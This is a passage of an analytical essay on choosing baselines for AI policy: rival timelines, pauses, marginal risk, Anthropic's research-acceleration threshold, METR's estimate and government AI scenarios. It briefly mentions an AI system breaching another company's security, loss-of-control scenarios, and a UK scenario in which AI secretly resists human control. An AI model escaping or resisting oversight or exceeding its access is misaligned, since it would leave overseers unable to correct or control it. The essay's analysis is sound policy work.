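The formula holds the rival's date fixed, which is right only if the rival would progress at the same rate whatever Anthropic did, as would a company that designs its own methods and ignores its competitors. But many developers learn from the leader. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the US lead over China at about four to eight months, yet estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development halted. Much of China's progress comes from algorithms discovered in the United States and from distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs. An analyst who extended China's recent progress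 would conclude that China would catch up about six months after a US halt, half the time the paper estimates.

Other people's responses to a delay can also make it less effective. Customers and investors might leave a company that slows down for its rivals, which could spend the money on faster development. Conversely, Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to superintelligence induces others to race. If so, some of its competitors' speed is a response to Anthropic, so Anthropic can't treat all of that speed as an outside pressure to hurry.

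A useful test is whether the rival's date would change if one's own decision changed. If it would, the analysis needs a different date for the rival in each scenario. Evidence could include how often the rival copies the leader's methods and whether it has moved up its own releases after the leader released something.

The effect of a pause also changes when several developers act together. Suppose four developers would each reach a dangerous capability in the following months, and that none reacts to the others:

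- Developer A: June
- Developer B: July
- Developer C: September
- Developer D: December

| Who pauses for a year | First arrival | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | July | 1 month |
| B, C or D alone | June | None |
| A, B and C | December | 6 months |
| All four | June of the next year | 12 months |

Developers B, C and D can each truthfully say that pausing alone would achieve nothing. The four separate effects add up to one month, but a joint pause would achieve twelve. The usual mistake is to calculate the effect of one developer's choice and use it to reject a plan for all four.

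Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why such plans are difficult. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Anthropic has accepted that a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing AI in the United States alone could gain at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades.

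### Is the arrival of AI inevitable?

People can extend "someone else will build it" into a claim that advanced AI will arrive at about the same time whatever anyone does. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, argued against treating its arrival as inevitable in her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She thought people who feared an AI catastrophe had dismissed slowing the technology down without properly examining the idea.

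Grace lists technologies that people have held back despite strong reasons to pursue them. US regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against group A strep from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about half a million people a year. Biologists agreed to pause some genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s while they worked out safety rules. Hardly anyone has tried to clone people, even though no worldwide treaty bans it.

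She also questions whether developers are in an arms race. The winner of an ordinary arms race gains an advantage. But if the first superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including its builders, a company that believed this would have a selfish reason to stop. Developers may be racing because they disagree about the danger, and evidence could change their minds.

The strongest reply is that AI is more profitable and harder to control than most of Grace's examples. A country gains little by being first to clone a person, but it could gain enormous wealth and military power from AI. Developers can copy software, and better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a given model needs, so a ban would have to cover more people every year. Also, many of the technologies on her list were only delayed. Researchers eventually resumed trials of strep vaccines, and farmers now grow genetically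 modified crops in many countries.

This is a good argument against expecting a few cautious companies to stop AI for good, but it doesn't show that they can't change when it arrives. A vaccine that arrives thirty years late is evidence that people can delay a valuable technology. More recently, Axios reports that OpenAI paused its model training after one of its systems breached another company's security, so companies can stop when they are alarmed enough. But that pause and Anthropic's delay lasted weeks, and a pause of several years would need much stronger support.

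An analyst can therefore reasonably expect advanced AI to arrive eventually without treating its date as fixed. The analyst should estimate the chance of a lasting slowdown, as well as the chance of a public response, and specify who would have to take part in the slowdown.

### How dangerous the world without the policy is

Two analysts can agree about every developer's behaviour and still report different benefits from a policy because they start from different levels of risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In one policy, the company moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in the period.

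| Chance of catastrophe without the policy | With the policy | Reduction in points | Proportional reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 51% | 24 | 32% |
| 25% | 14% | 11 | 44% |

The policy prevents more than twice as much risk, in percentage points, under the more dangerous baseline, but it removes a larger share of the risk under the safer one. A campaigner could choose whichever measure makes the policy look better, so a fair report should give the risk both with and without the policy.

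Some conclusions, however, don't depend on the baseline. Whether the starting risk is 25% or 75%, the policy comes within one percentage point of the best rule that Gan tested among those that also reduce capability research. A regulator would need to settle the starting risk to decide whether the policy is worth its cost to customers, but not to choose between these two rules.

Gan's policy also leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, so it would achieve nothing by the measure Lifland used for Anthropic's delay. In Gan's model, however, it removes about a third or more of the risk.

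### The people who die while others wait

Delays also have downsides, and measuring them requires a separate baseline. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would postpone superintelligence by 126 days. At 170,000 deaths a day, the figure in Bostrom's 2026 paper, about 21 million people would die during that delay.

Not all of those deaths would result from the delay, because superintelligence might fail to prevent them or might kill everyone. If superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise save all 21 million people, the delay causes about 17 million deaths on average. With just over 8 billion people alive, the delay would have to reduce the risk by only about 0.2 percentage points to save as many.

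Amodei accepts that delaying AI can do harm. His own father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later. But he compares AI that arrives early with safer AI that arrives later, and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom compares building superintelligence with never building it, which doesn't show whether a delay would be worthwhile.

But his figures of 40 remaining years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with a safe one can be used for both questions. A simple way to add a delay is to assume that everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying in each year of waiting, which matches the 40-year average. The risks in the table are invented.

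| Choice | Average remaining years of life |
|---|---|
| Never build superintelligence | 40 |
| Launch now, with a 20% risk | 1,120 |
| Launch in two years, still with a 20% risk | 1,067 |
| Launch in two years, with a 10% risk | 1,200 |

Launching now looks far better than never launching. It is slightly better than a delay that achieves nothing, and clearly worse than a delay that halves the risk. Someone who cites the first comparison to argue against a two-year pause is therefore using the wrong baseline, because few supporters of such a pause want to wait forever.

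The best timing depends on how quickly waiting makes superintelligence safer. At a 20% risk, another year of delay is worthwhile in this calculation if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is zero when the risk starts at 5%, about eight months at 20% and about nine years at 50%. In his paper, Bostrom also assumes that safety can improve over time. Under many of the assumptions he tries, he favours moving quickly towards the technology and then pausing briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

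The result also depends on the baseline death rate. The simple calculation has 2.5% of people dying every year, but about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so spreading their deaths evenly overstates how many would die during a short delay. At the actual death rate, a one-year delay when the risk is 20% would have to lower that risk by only about half a percentage point to be worthwhile.

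Counting future generations changes the answer far more. In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom calculated that, for someone who values all future lives equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. His 2026 calculation leaves out future lives, so its case for speed is strongest for readers who think the interests of people living now should decide the question.

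### Testing forecasts of what a policy would do

All these estimates depend on assumptions about a world that may never exist. One way to check them is to collect conditional forecasts from many people. The forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, have done this for AI policies. In a typical pair of questions, forecasters estimate how likely an outcome is if a law passes and if it doesn't.

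The difference between the two answers is easy to mistake for the effect of the law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world is equally likely to become frightening or stay calm, and that frightened legislators are more likely to act:

| World | Chance the law passes | Risk with the law | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Calm | 20% | 4% | 6% |

The law lowers the risk by a third in both worlds, from 30% to 20% in the frightening one and from 6% to 4% in the calm one. If it passes, there is an 80% chance that the world is frightening, so an accurate forecast of the risk is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 4% = 16.8%. If it doesn't pass, there is an 80% chance that the world is calm, so the forecast is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 6% = 10.8%. Comparing the two forecasts makes the law appear to raise the risk by 6 points, but it lowers the average risk across the two worlds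 by 6 points, from 18% to 12%.

An insurer deciding what to charge after the law passes can use the 16.8% directly, but a legislator deciding how to vote can't subtract one forecast from the other to estimate the law's effect unless the two describe otherwise similar worlds. Question writers can reduce this problem by adding the warning signs to the condition, such as by asking about the law's effect if no serious AI accident happens before the vote, but they can rarely list everything that influences both the vote and the outcome.

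When forecasters predict what will happen with and without a law, only one of the two forecasts can be tested, because the law either passes or it doesn't. Over many laws, they can build a record on both kinds of forecast, but that record shows how well they predict outcomes, which isn't the same as predicting a law's effects.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) uses simulated worlds in which researchers can run the same history with and without an intervention, so they can calculate its true effect within the simulation and compare it with a forecaster's estimate. A forecaster who mistook the dangers that prompt a law for the law's effects would do badly on such a test, even if their forecasts for worlds with and without the law were each accurate. When chance affects the outcome, researchers need to repeat the runs or keep the random events the same in both, or they may mistake luck for an effect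 of the intervention.

Good results in a simulation show that a forecaster can predict the effects of interventions under the simulation's rules. They are weaker evidence that the forecaster can do the same for real AI policy, because the rules may leave out the reactions that matter most. For example, if simulated companies never copy each other, a forecaster could get every answer right and still misjudge how a US pause would affect China.

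Companies could also run randomized experiments. Anthropic has adopted its 14-day wait as an experiment, but applying it to the whole company leaves no comparison group. Before applying it to everyone, Anthropic could give a new model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams and make the other half wait two weeks. The difference in their output would help show how much a late model slows research, which the three-day estimate depends on. The measured slowdown would probably be too low, because teams that had to wait would still learn from those that didn't.

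## Baselines inside risk assessments and safety thresholds

A company deciding whether to release an AI model needs the same kind of subtraction as a legislator voting on a law, with the release as the action. Risk assessors call the result *marginal risk*:

**marginal risk = risk with the system − risk without it**

Suppose criminals who use a new model steal $12 million a year. If they would have stolen $10 million without it, the model's marginal risk is $2 million a year. Blaming the model for the whole $12 million would overstate its effect sixfold.

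Much of this framing comes from a dispute about open models, whose developers publish the weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues concluded that existing research could not yet determine how much risk open models add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. Evidence that a model can help with something dangerous is not enough to establish added risk, because people may be able to get the same help elsewhere.

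### Estimating the same attack twice

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn the subtraction into a procedure, which they have tested mostly on cyberattacks:

1. Choose specific scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
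3. Estimate every quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI. These estimates rely heavily on base rates, meaning how often such events have happened in the past, and on incident reports.
4. Choose benchmarks with tasks that resemble the stages of the attack.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates in a computer simulation that draws values at random from each expert's range, which gives a spread of possible damage instead of a single number.

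Here is a simplified example with invented numbers and no ranges:

| Input | Without a language model | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance of breaking in | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then locking the victim's files | 50% | 60% |
| Chance that the victim then pays | 10% | 10% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1 million |
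| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $32.4 million |

The marginal risk is $22.4 million a year. No input rises by more than half, but the increases multiply, so the damage more than triples. An assessor who checked only whether the model made each stage much easier could miss this increase in damage and would miss the extra attackers.

The two columns rest on different kinds of evidence. The baseline comes largely from records. Murray and colleagues also sent twelve probabilities to a cybersecurity expert for review, after falsifying three of them to test whether the expert was paying attention. The expert objected to all three false ones, which is encouraging, though they tested only one expert. The estimates with AI depend much more on opinion. Experts estimate separately, discuss their estimates and then revise them, but they still have to guess how success on a benchmark translates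 into success against a real company. So few people know both AI and the relevant kind of attack that Murray and colleagues also use language models as estimators.

The baseline gets harder to estimate as AI spreads. Criminals already use language models, so recent incident records include attacks that AI made possible. An analyst who uses those records to estimate the risk without AI will overestimate the baseline and underestimate the marginal risk. Older records avoid that problem, but they don't reflect current defences.

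### When history offers no baseline

The procedure needs a change for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. Murray and colleagues note that such scenarios have no baseline. Loss of control cannot happen without AI, unlike computer break-ins, which were happening long before language models existed. The risk without AI is therefore zero by definition, and the whole risk counts as marginal. There are also no base rates to start from, so every number has to come from theory, experiments or judgement.

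Assessing the risk of adding one more system to a world that already has many requires a baseline, which is the risk from the existing systems. If those systems carry a 5% risk of escaping control and a new one would raise it to 6%, the new system's marginal risk is 1 percentage point. Neither the 5% nor the 6% could be calculated by counting past disasters.

The past can be a poor guide even to harms that have a history. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has imagined. An estimate based on observed history includes only the first group.

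Suppose a country's hospitals suffer 10 AI-assisted attacks a year, each costing $1 million. An estimate based on past losses would put the expected loss at $10 million a year. If there is also a 1% chance each year of an attack that shuts every hospital at once and costs $5 billion, that adds $50 million to the expected annual loss. The historical estimate leaves out five-sixths of the total, but it will look accurate in most years.

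A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. An event with a 14% chance of happening each year still has about a 5% chance of not happening in 20 years. Going 20 years without the event is good evidence against a yearly risk of 30%, but it can't distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.1%, and that difference matters a great deal if the event would kill millions of people.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios of disasters that haven't happened, and that insurance underwriters separately estimate their likelihood and cost. The two groups would repeat the exercise so that fewer possible disasters remain unimagined. Carpenter and colleagues think this could also reduce exaggerated fears, because an underwriter has to estimate the probability of every step in a frightening story. There is a precedent in American terrorism insurance, where a 2024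 government data request required insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta.

The method can't account for what nobody thinks of, and a 1% estimate for an unprecedented attack may be wrong by a factor of ten. But leaving the attack out treats its probability as zero, which is usually a worse guess.

### What "without it" means

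Assessors of misuse have to decide what people could use if they didn't have the new model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team with little training attempts a dangerous laboratory procedure:

| What the team can use | Chance of success | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks only | 2% | 10 points |
| A search engine | 5% | 7 points |
| The company's previous model | 9% | 3 points |
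| A rival's model, already released | 11% | 1 point |
| The new model | 12% | |

All four figures in the right-hand column are correct, and the company can truthfully advertise the smallest. That figure is the right one for predicting what would change the day after the release, if attackers can actually use the rival's model. A government deciding how strictly to control laboratory equipment sales should care about the 12% itself, whichever products it comes from.

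Studies with human participants usually set the baseline by choosing which tools the comparison group can use. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which teams played terrorists planning a biological attack. Language models made little appreciable difference to the plans. Because every team had internet access, the exercise measured what the models of that time added to web search. It provides no evidence about the combined effect of AI and the internet, and little about the far stronger models of 2026.

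A comparison with a rival's model or an earlier one also shifts with every release. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, avoids this by using a fixed reference point. The threshold concerns AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. To judge whether a team would "otherwise" need such an expert, Anthropic suggests imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

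### Ten releases of one point each

The advantage of a fixed reference is clearest over many releases. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 2%, each of the next ten models raises it by 1 percentage point, and a regulator forbids any release that adds more than 2 points.

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
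| 1st | 2% | 3% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 2nd | 3% | 4% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 5th | 6% | 7% | 1 point | 5 points |
| 10th | 11% | 12% | 1 point | 10 points |

Every release passes, and the risk rises sixfold, from 2% to 12%. If the regulator had instead capped the risk at 5 percentage points above the original 2%, the sixth release would have failed. This could happen without developers coordinating or hiding anything. Ten companies could each release one model and publish an honest assessment showing a small marginal risk.

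The tenth developer can reasonably reply that the first nine models are already available, so refusing the tenth release would leave the risk at 11%. If the tenth model is no better than the ninth, refusing it would achieve almost nothing. It would also deprive honest customers of a useful product. This argument is sound for that developer's decision at that time, but it doesn't show that a 12% risk is acceptable. Nor does it give a regulator who can set rules for all ten developers a reason to judge their models one at a time.

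It also depends on the models being equivalent in practice. A developer can't supervise or recall an open model, so releasing one may add a lot of risk even if its test scores match those of a model that people could previously use only under supervision.

The argument is weaker still when the equivalent model doesn't exist yet. If two companies each plan to release a dangerous model in June, each can cite the other's planned release and describe its own marginal risk as close to zero, just as each developer in a race can dismiss the idea of pausing alone.

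### Safety policies that depend on competitors

AI companies have written this reasoning into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Until then, its policy committed it to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability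 to do safety research. Anthropic wrote in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The version in force since July 2026 ties some of Anthropic's commitments to its rivals' behaviour. These commitments concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
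|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong case that it is safe | Match or exceed those competitors' protection, and delay as needed until it does |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

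Anthropic promises to delay if it is alone in the lead or if its competitors all have strong protection. One careless competitor can prevent both conditions from being met, as when three rivals have highly capable models but only two can show that they are safe. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it doesn't promise to.

The policy makes it harder to use marginal risk as an excuse. Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic partly justifies going ahead by pointing to other developers, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. When that argument is a major part of its justification, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight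 body, must approve the report, instead of just the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

These rules are useful because, in the example of ten releases, they would require the tenth developer to report both the 12% and the 1 point. But they apply to one company, and readers still have to trust its account of what its competitors' models can do.

### What counts as doubling the pace of research

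The threshold for automated research needs a baseline too, because its subject is acceleration, and a company can only accelerate relative to some earlier or expected pace. Anthropic considers it met in either of two cases. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three parts:

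- Anthropic must "observe or expect" that overall AI capabilities are improving at "double the rate of progress".
- The automation of research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a ninefold improvement. At double the rate, the improvement in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

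Meeting Anthropic's threshold is far more demanding than doubling researchers' output. If computing power still only triples in that year, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes for simplicity that labour and computing power matter equally for finding better algorithms, so the speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms. She puts the speed-up in algorithms at two to three times, so researchers would have to work roughly four to nine times as fast. A company that measured researchers' productivity would therefore announce a doubling long before it met Anthropic's threshold.

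The doubling must hold against two references. One is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The other is the fastest extended pace it has actually seen "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". Invented numbers show why both matter:

| What is happening | Expected pace without AI's help | Fastest past pace without AI's help | Actual pace | Doubled against both? |
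|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research | 10 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| AI makes up for a slump in other inputs | 4 | 10 | 10 | No, it only equals the past pace |
| Extra computing power explains half the speed-up | 15 | 10 | 20 | No, it is less than twice 15 |

Anthropic revised the policy in July 2026 partly to settle the case in the second row. Staff had asked whether a constant or slowing pace would count if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic decided it would not, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a constant pace might stay constant. That choice is sensible for this purpose, but assessing how dependent the company has become on its own models would require comparing the pace with what it would have been without AI. By that comparison, AI has made research two and a half times as fast.

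### METR's estimate

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. They reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace of improvement, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

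The estimate also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

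METR's conclusion also rests on evidence that outsiders can't see. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The public benchmark figures alone would justify less confidence than METR has.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. A rough calculation shows what this implies for Anthropic's two references:

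1. Call the old pace 1. The current pace is 1.9, so the increase is 0.9.
2. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it contributes 0.72, and other causes contribute 0.18.
3. Without AI's help, the pace would therefore be 1.18.
4. Against the old pace, the speed-up is 1.9. Against the pace expected without AI, it is 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6.

On these figures, Anthropic has almost doubled its past pace but is well short of doubling the pace it would expect today without AI. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have to reach about 2.7 times its past pace to do that. The 80% is a guess, and the causes may multiply rather than add, so this calculation can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. But it may help explain why informed people disagree. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She summarises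 the test as a doubling of the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, which is easier to meet here than a doubling of the pace expected today without AI.

### A fixed reference or last year's pace

Reports of METR's finding use different reference periods. METR compares the recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025. Cotra's summary compares it with the previous twelve months, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as working about twice as fast as "a year ago". All three comparisons give roughly the same number today, but the numbers will diverge if progress keeps accelerating, because METR's dates are fixed while "a year ago" moves forward.

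Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's models gain 10 points in the reference year and that the yearly gain then grows by 40% every year:

| Year | Points gained | Against the fixed reference year | Against the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference year | 10 | 1.0 times | |
| 1 | 14 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 19.6 | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 27.4 | 2.7 times | 1.4 times |
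| 4 | 38.4 | 3.8 times | 1.4 times |

The company would never reach a threshold set at twice the previous year's pace, even though it ends up moving almost four times as fast as it started. The ten small releases raised the same problem, but with risk instead of speed.

Anthropic's threshold does not specify calendar dates for its past reference, which is the fastest pace over at least three generations of models, as long as AI was not yet contributing significantly. This reference is mostly fixed, since later years with heavy use of AI don't qualify. But Anthropic has to decide when AI's contribution became significant, and that decision can raise the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was fairly confident that its 2025 speed-up had come from factors other than AI. If a faster stretch of 2025 counted as progress without AI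 and was 1.5 times the earlier pace, doubling the reference pace would require three times the earlier pace. Naming the reference period in the policy would remove this discretion.

### Meeting a threshold on expected progress

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to a private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from that version's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking they had not.

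On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had now met the threshold. It based this, in words that Zinner quotes, "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the company had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

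The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Including expectations makes sense because benchmark scores measure a finished model, months after the research behind it. If AI doubled the speed of research in January and the company needed three new models to confirm the trend, it might not know until the end of the year. By then it could have made progress that would normally take a year and a half or more, without the extra precautions. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously failed to identify such accelerations until after they happened.

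However, outsiders can't check the judgement. They can compare an observed doubling with test scores, as METR did, but an expected doubling depends on forecasts, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when. In this case, the expectation led the company to declare the threshold met early, which was the cautious choice. The wording would be more worrying if a company could also use an optimistic forecast to declare that a threshold it had visibly crossed no longer applied.

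Anthropic's plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, keeping and analysing records of all critical AI development, and systematic checks of its models' alignment. It doesn't commit to the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Whether it must delay a highly capable model still depends on its competitors. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may not often be clearly alone in the lead.

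## Working with several baselines and revising them

Anthropic declared that its threshold had been met based on a single expectation about future progress. A government planning schools, benefits and police budgets for 2030 can't rely on one expectation as easily, because informed people still disagree widely about AI, and the best plan for one future may be a bad plan for another.

One baseline is enough when the decision would be the same under every plausible alternative, as with the choice between two computing rules in Gan's model. An analyst can check this by repeating the calculation with other baselines. If the recommendation changes, decision-makers need to see more than one baseline.

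### Three sets of scenarios for AI

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four possible futures for AI in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a report for the OECD. They used evidence available up to October 2025, interviewed nine experts and wrote a short story about each future. They also projected METR's time horizons for software tasks forward under four different rules.

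| Scenario | Rule for the time horizon | Horizon in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Stops at twice its 2025 level | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | Computer chips |
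| Progress accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing |

A day in this table has 24 hours, so 24 days is 576 hours, or more than 14 ordinary working weeks. Hobbs and colleagues admit that the 10% in the last row is fairly arbitrary. If each doubling were 3% faster, the accelerating future would arrive in 2034, and if each were 30% faster, it would arrive in 2027.

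The software figures in the first two rows went out of date within a year. METR's November figure of 27 hours is about six times the level reached in the scenario where progress stalls. Even if the horizon now doubled only every seven months, it would pass two days in May 2027, three years earlier than in the scenario where progress slows. Hobbs and colleagues made similar projections for six other kinds of task, including driving and controlling a simulated robot arm. METR's new figure doesn't cover those tasks, so progress on them could still stall.

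The OECD scenarios are also awkward baselines for some policies. Hobbs and colleagues use the same scenario for stalled progress whether the cause is technical limits, a collapse in investment or a policy that deliberately stops development. A government that used this scenario to measure the effect of a halt might be comparing the halt with a world where a policy had already stopped development.

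The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) avoids that problem, at least for British policy, by leaving out any UK government intervention. It presents five scenarios as a "shared baseline" for all departments. A shared baseline is useful because the departments' plans have to fit together. If the finance ministry assumed that AI would destroy few jobs while the employment ministry prepared for mass unemployment, the government would count on tax revenue from people it also expected to be on benefits.

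| Scenario | AI progress | What else happens by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Organisations give AI little autonomy, job losses stay within certain sectors, and cyber defences mostly keep up |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Open models nearly match the best closed ones, many people lose their jobs, and attackers outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | People stay involved in most tasks, new jobs appear, and the economy booms |
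| Transformation Economy | Continues | Companies automate most remote work, unemployment reaches recession levels, and profits flow abroad |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work and secretly resists human control |

AI is equally capable in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but only one of the two scenarios is fairly calm. This illustrates Hourcade and Robinson's point that several futures are possible without new policy. A set of baselines that varied only the speed of AI progress would not show this.

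Officials built the original version in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five important uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations (2⁵). After they removed the implausible or incoherent ones, 13 remained, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Because the experts were choosing for variety, the number of scenarios with a given outcome is not evidence of how likely that outcome is. For example, many people lose their jobs in three of the five current scenarios, but this does not mean the chance of mass job losses is 60%.

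The 2026 revision kept the main uncertainties, separated job losses from AI adoption, and rewrote every scenario. It also added Augmented Growth to better balance risks and opportunities. None of the five scenarios has a plateau, and even at the lowest capability score, AI in 2030 is substantially better than in 2026.

Leaving out only British policy creates a problem in Augmented Growth, where allied countries agree on international safety standards that Britain would presumably help to write. An official testing a British proposal for such standards would first have to remove them from the scenario, or the proposal would seem to achieve very little.

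The German appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* gives European decision-makers three projections that differ only in how fast AI improves over 36 months. It assigns a 5% probability to a plateau, 50% to continued progress at the recent pace and 45% to acceleration. The institute recommends 19 measures for all three projections and another 12 to prepare for the two faster ones. A government can adopt the 19 without knowing which projection is most likely. The case for the other 12 depends on the probabilities, and the faster projections' combined chance of 95%, by the institute's estimate, is a reason to start on those too.

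### Arguments for and against probabilities

Leaving out probabilities is harder to defend because officials cannot always find a plan that works in every scenario. According to *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a strategy is more likely to work in some scenarios than in others, so planners have to judge which scenarios are likelier. Readers also supply their own probabilities when a publisher gives none, as they did with the climate scenario RCP8.5. A published probability at least shows how likely the publisher thinks a scenario is, and other people can check it later.

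The Government Office for Science treats the future of AI as a case of deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. It argues that neither more data nor probability calculations can resolve this. Climate modellers refused to assign probabilities to their scenarios because they found the available methods too subjective. Both are good reasons to distrust a precise probability. But a minister who spends money on one scenario and ignores another has still made a judgement about their likelihood.

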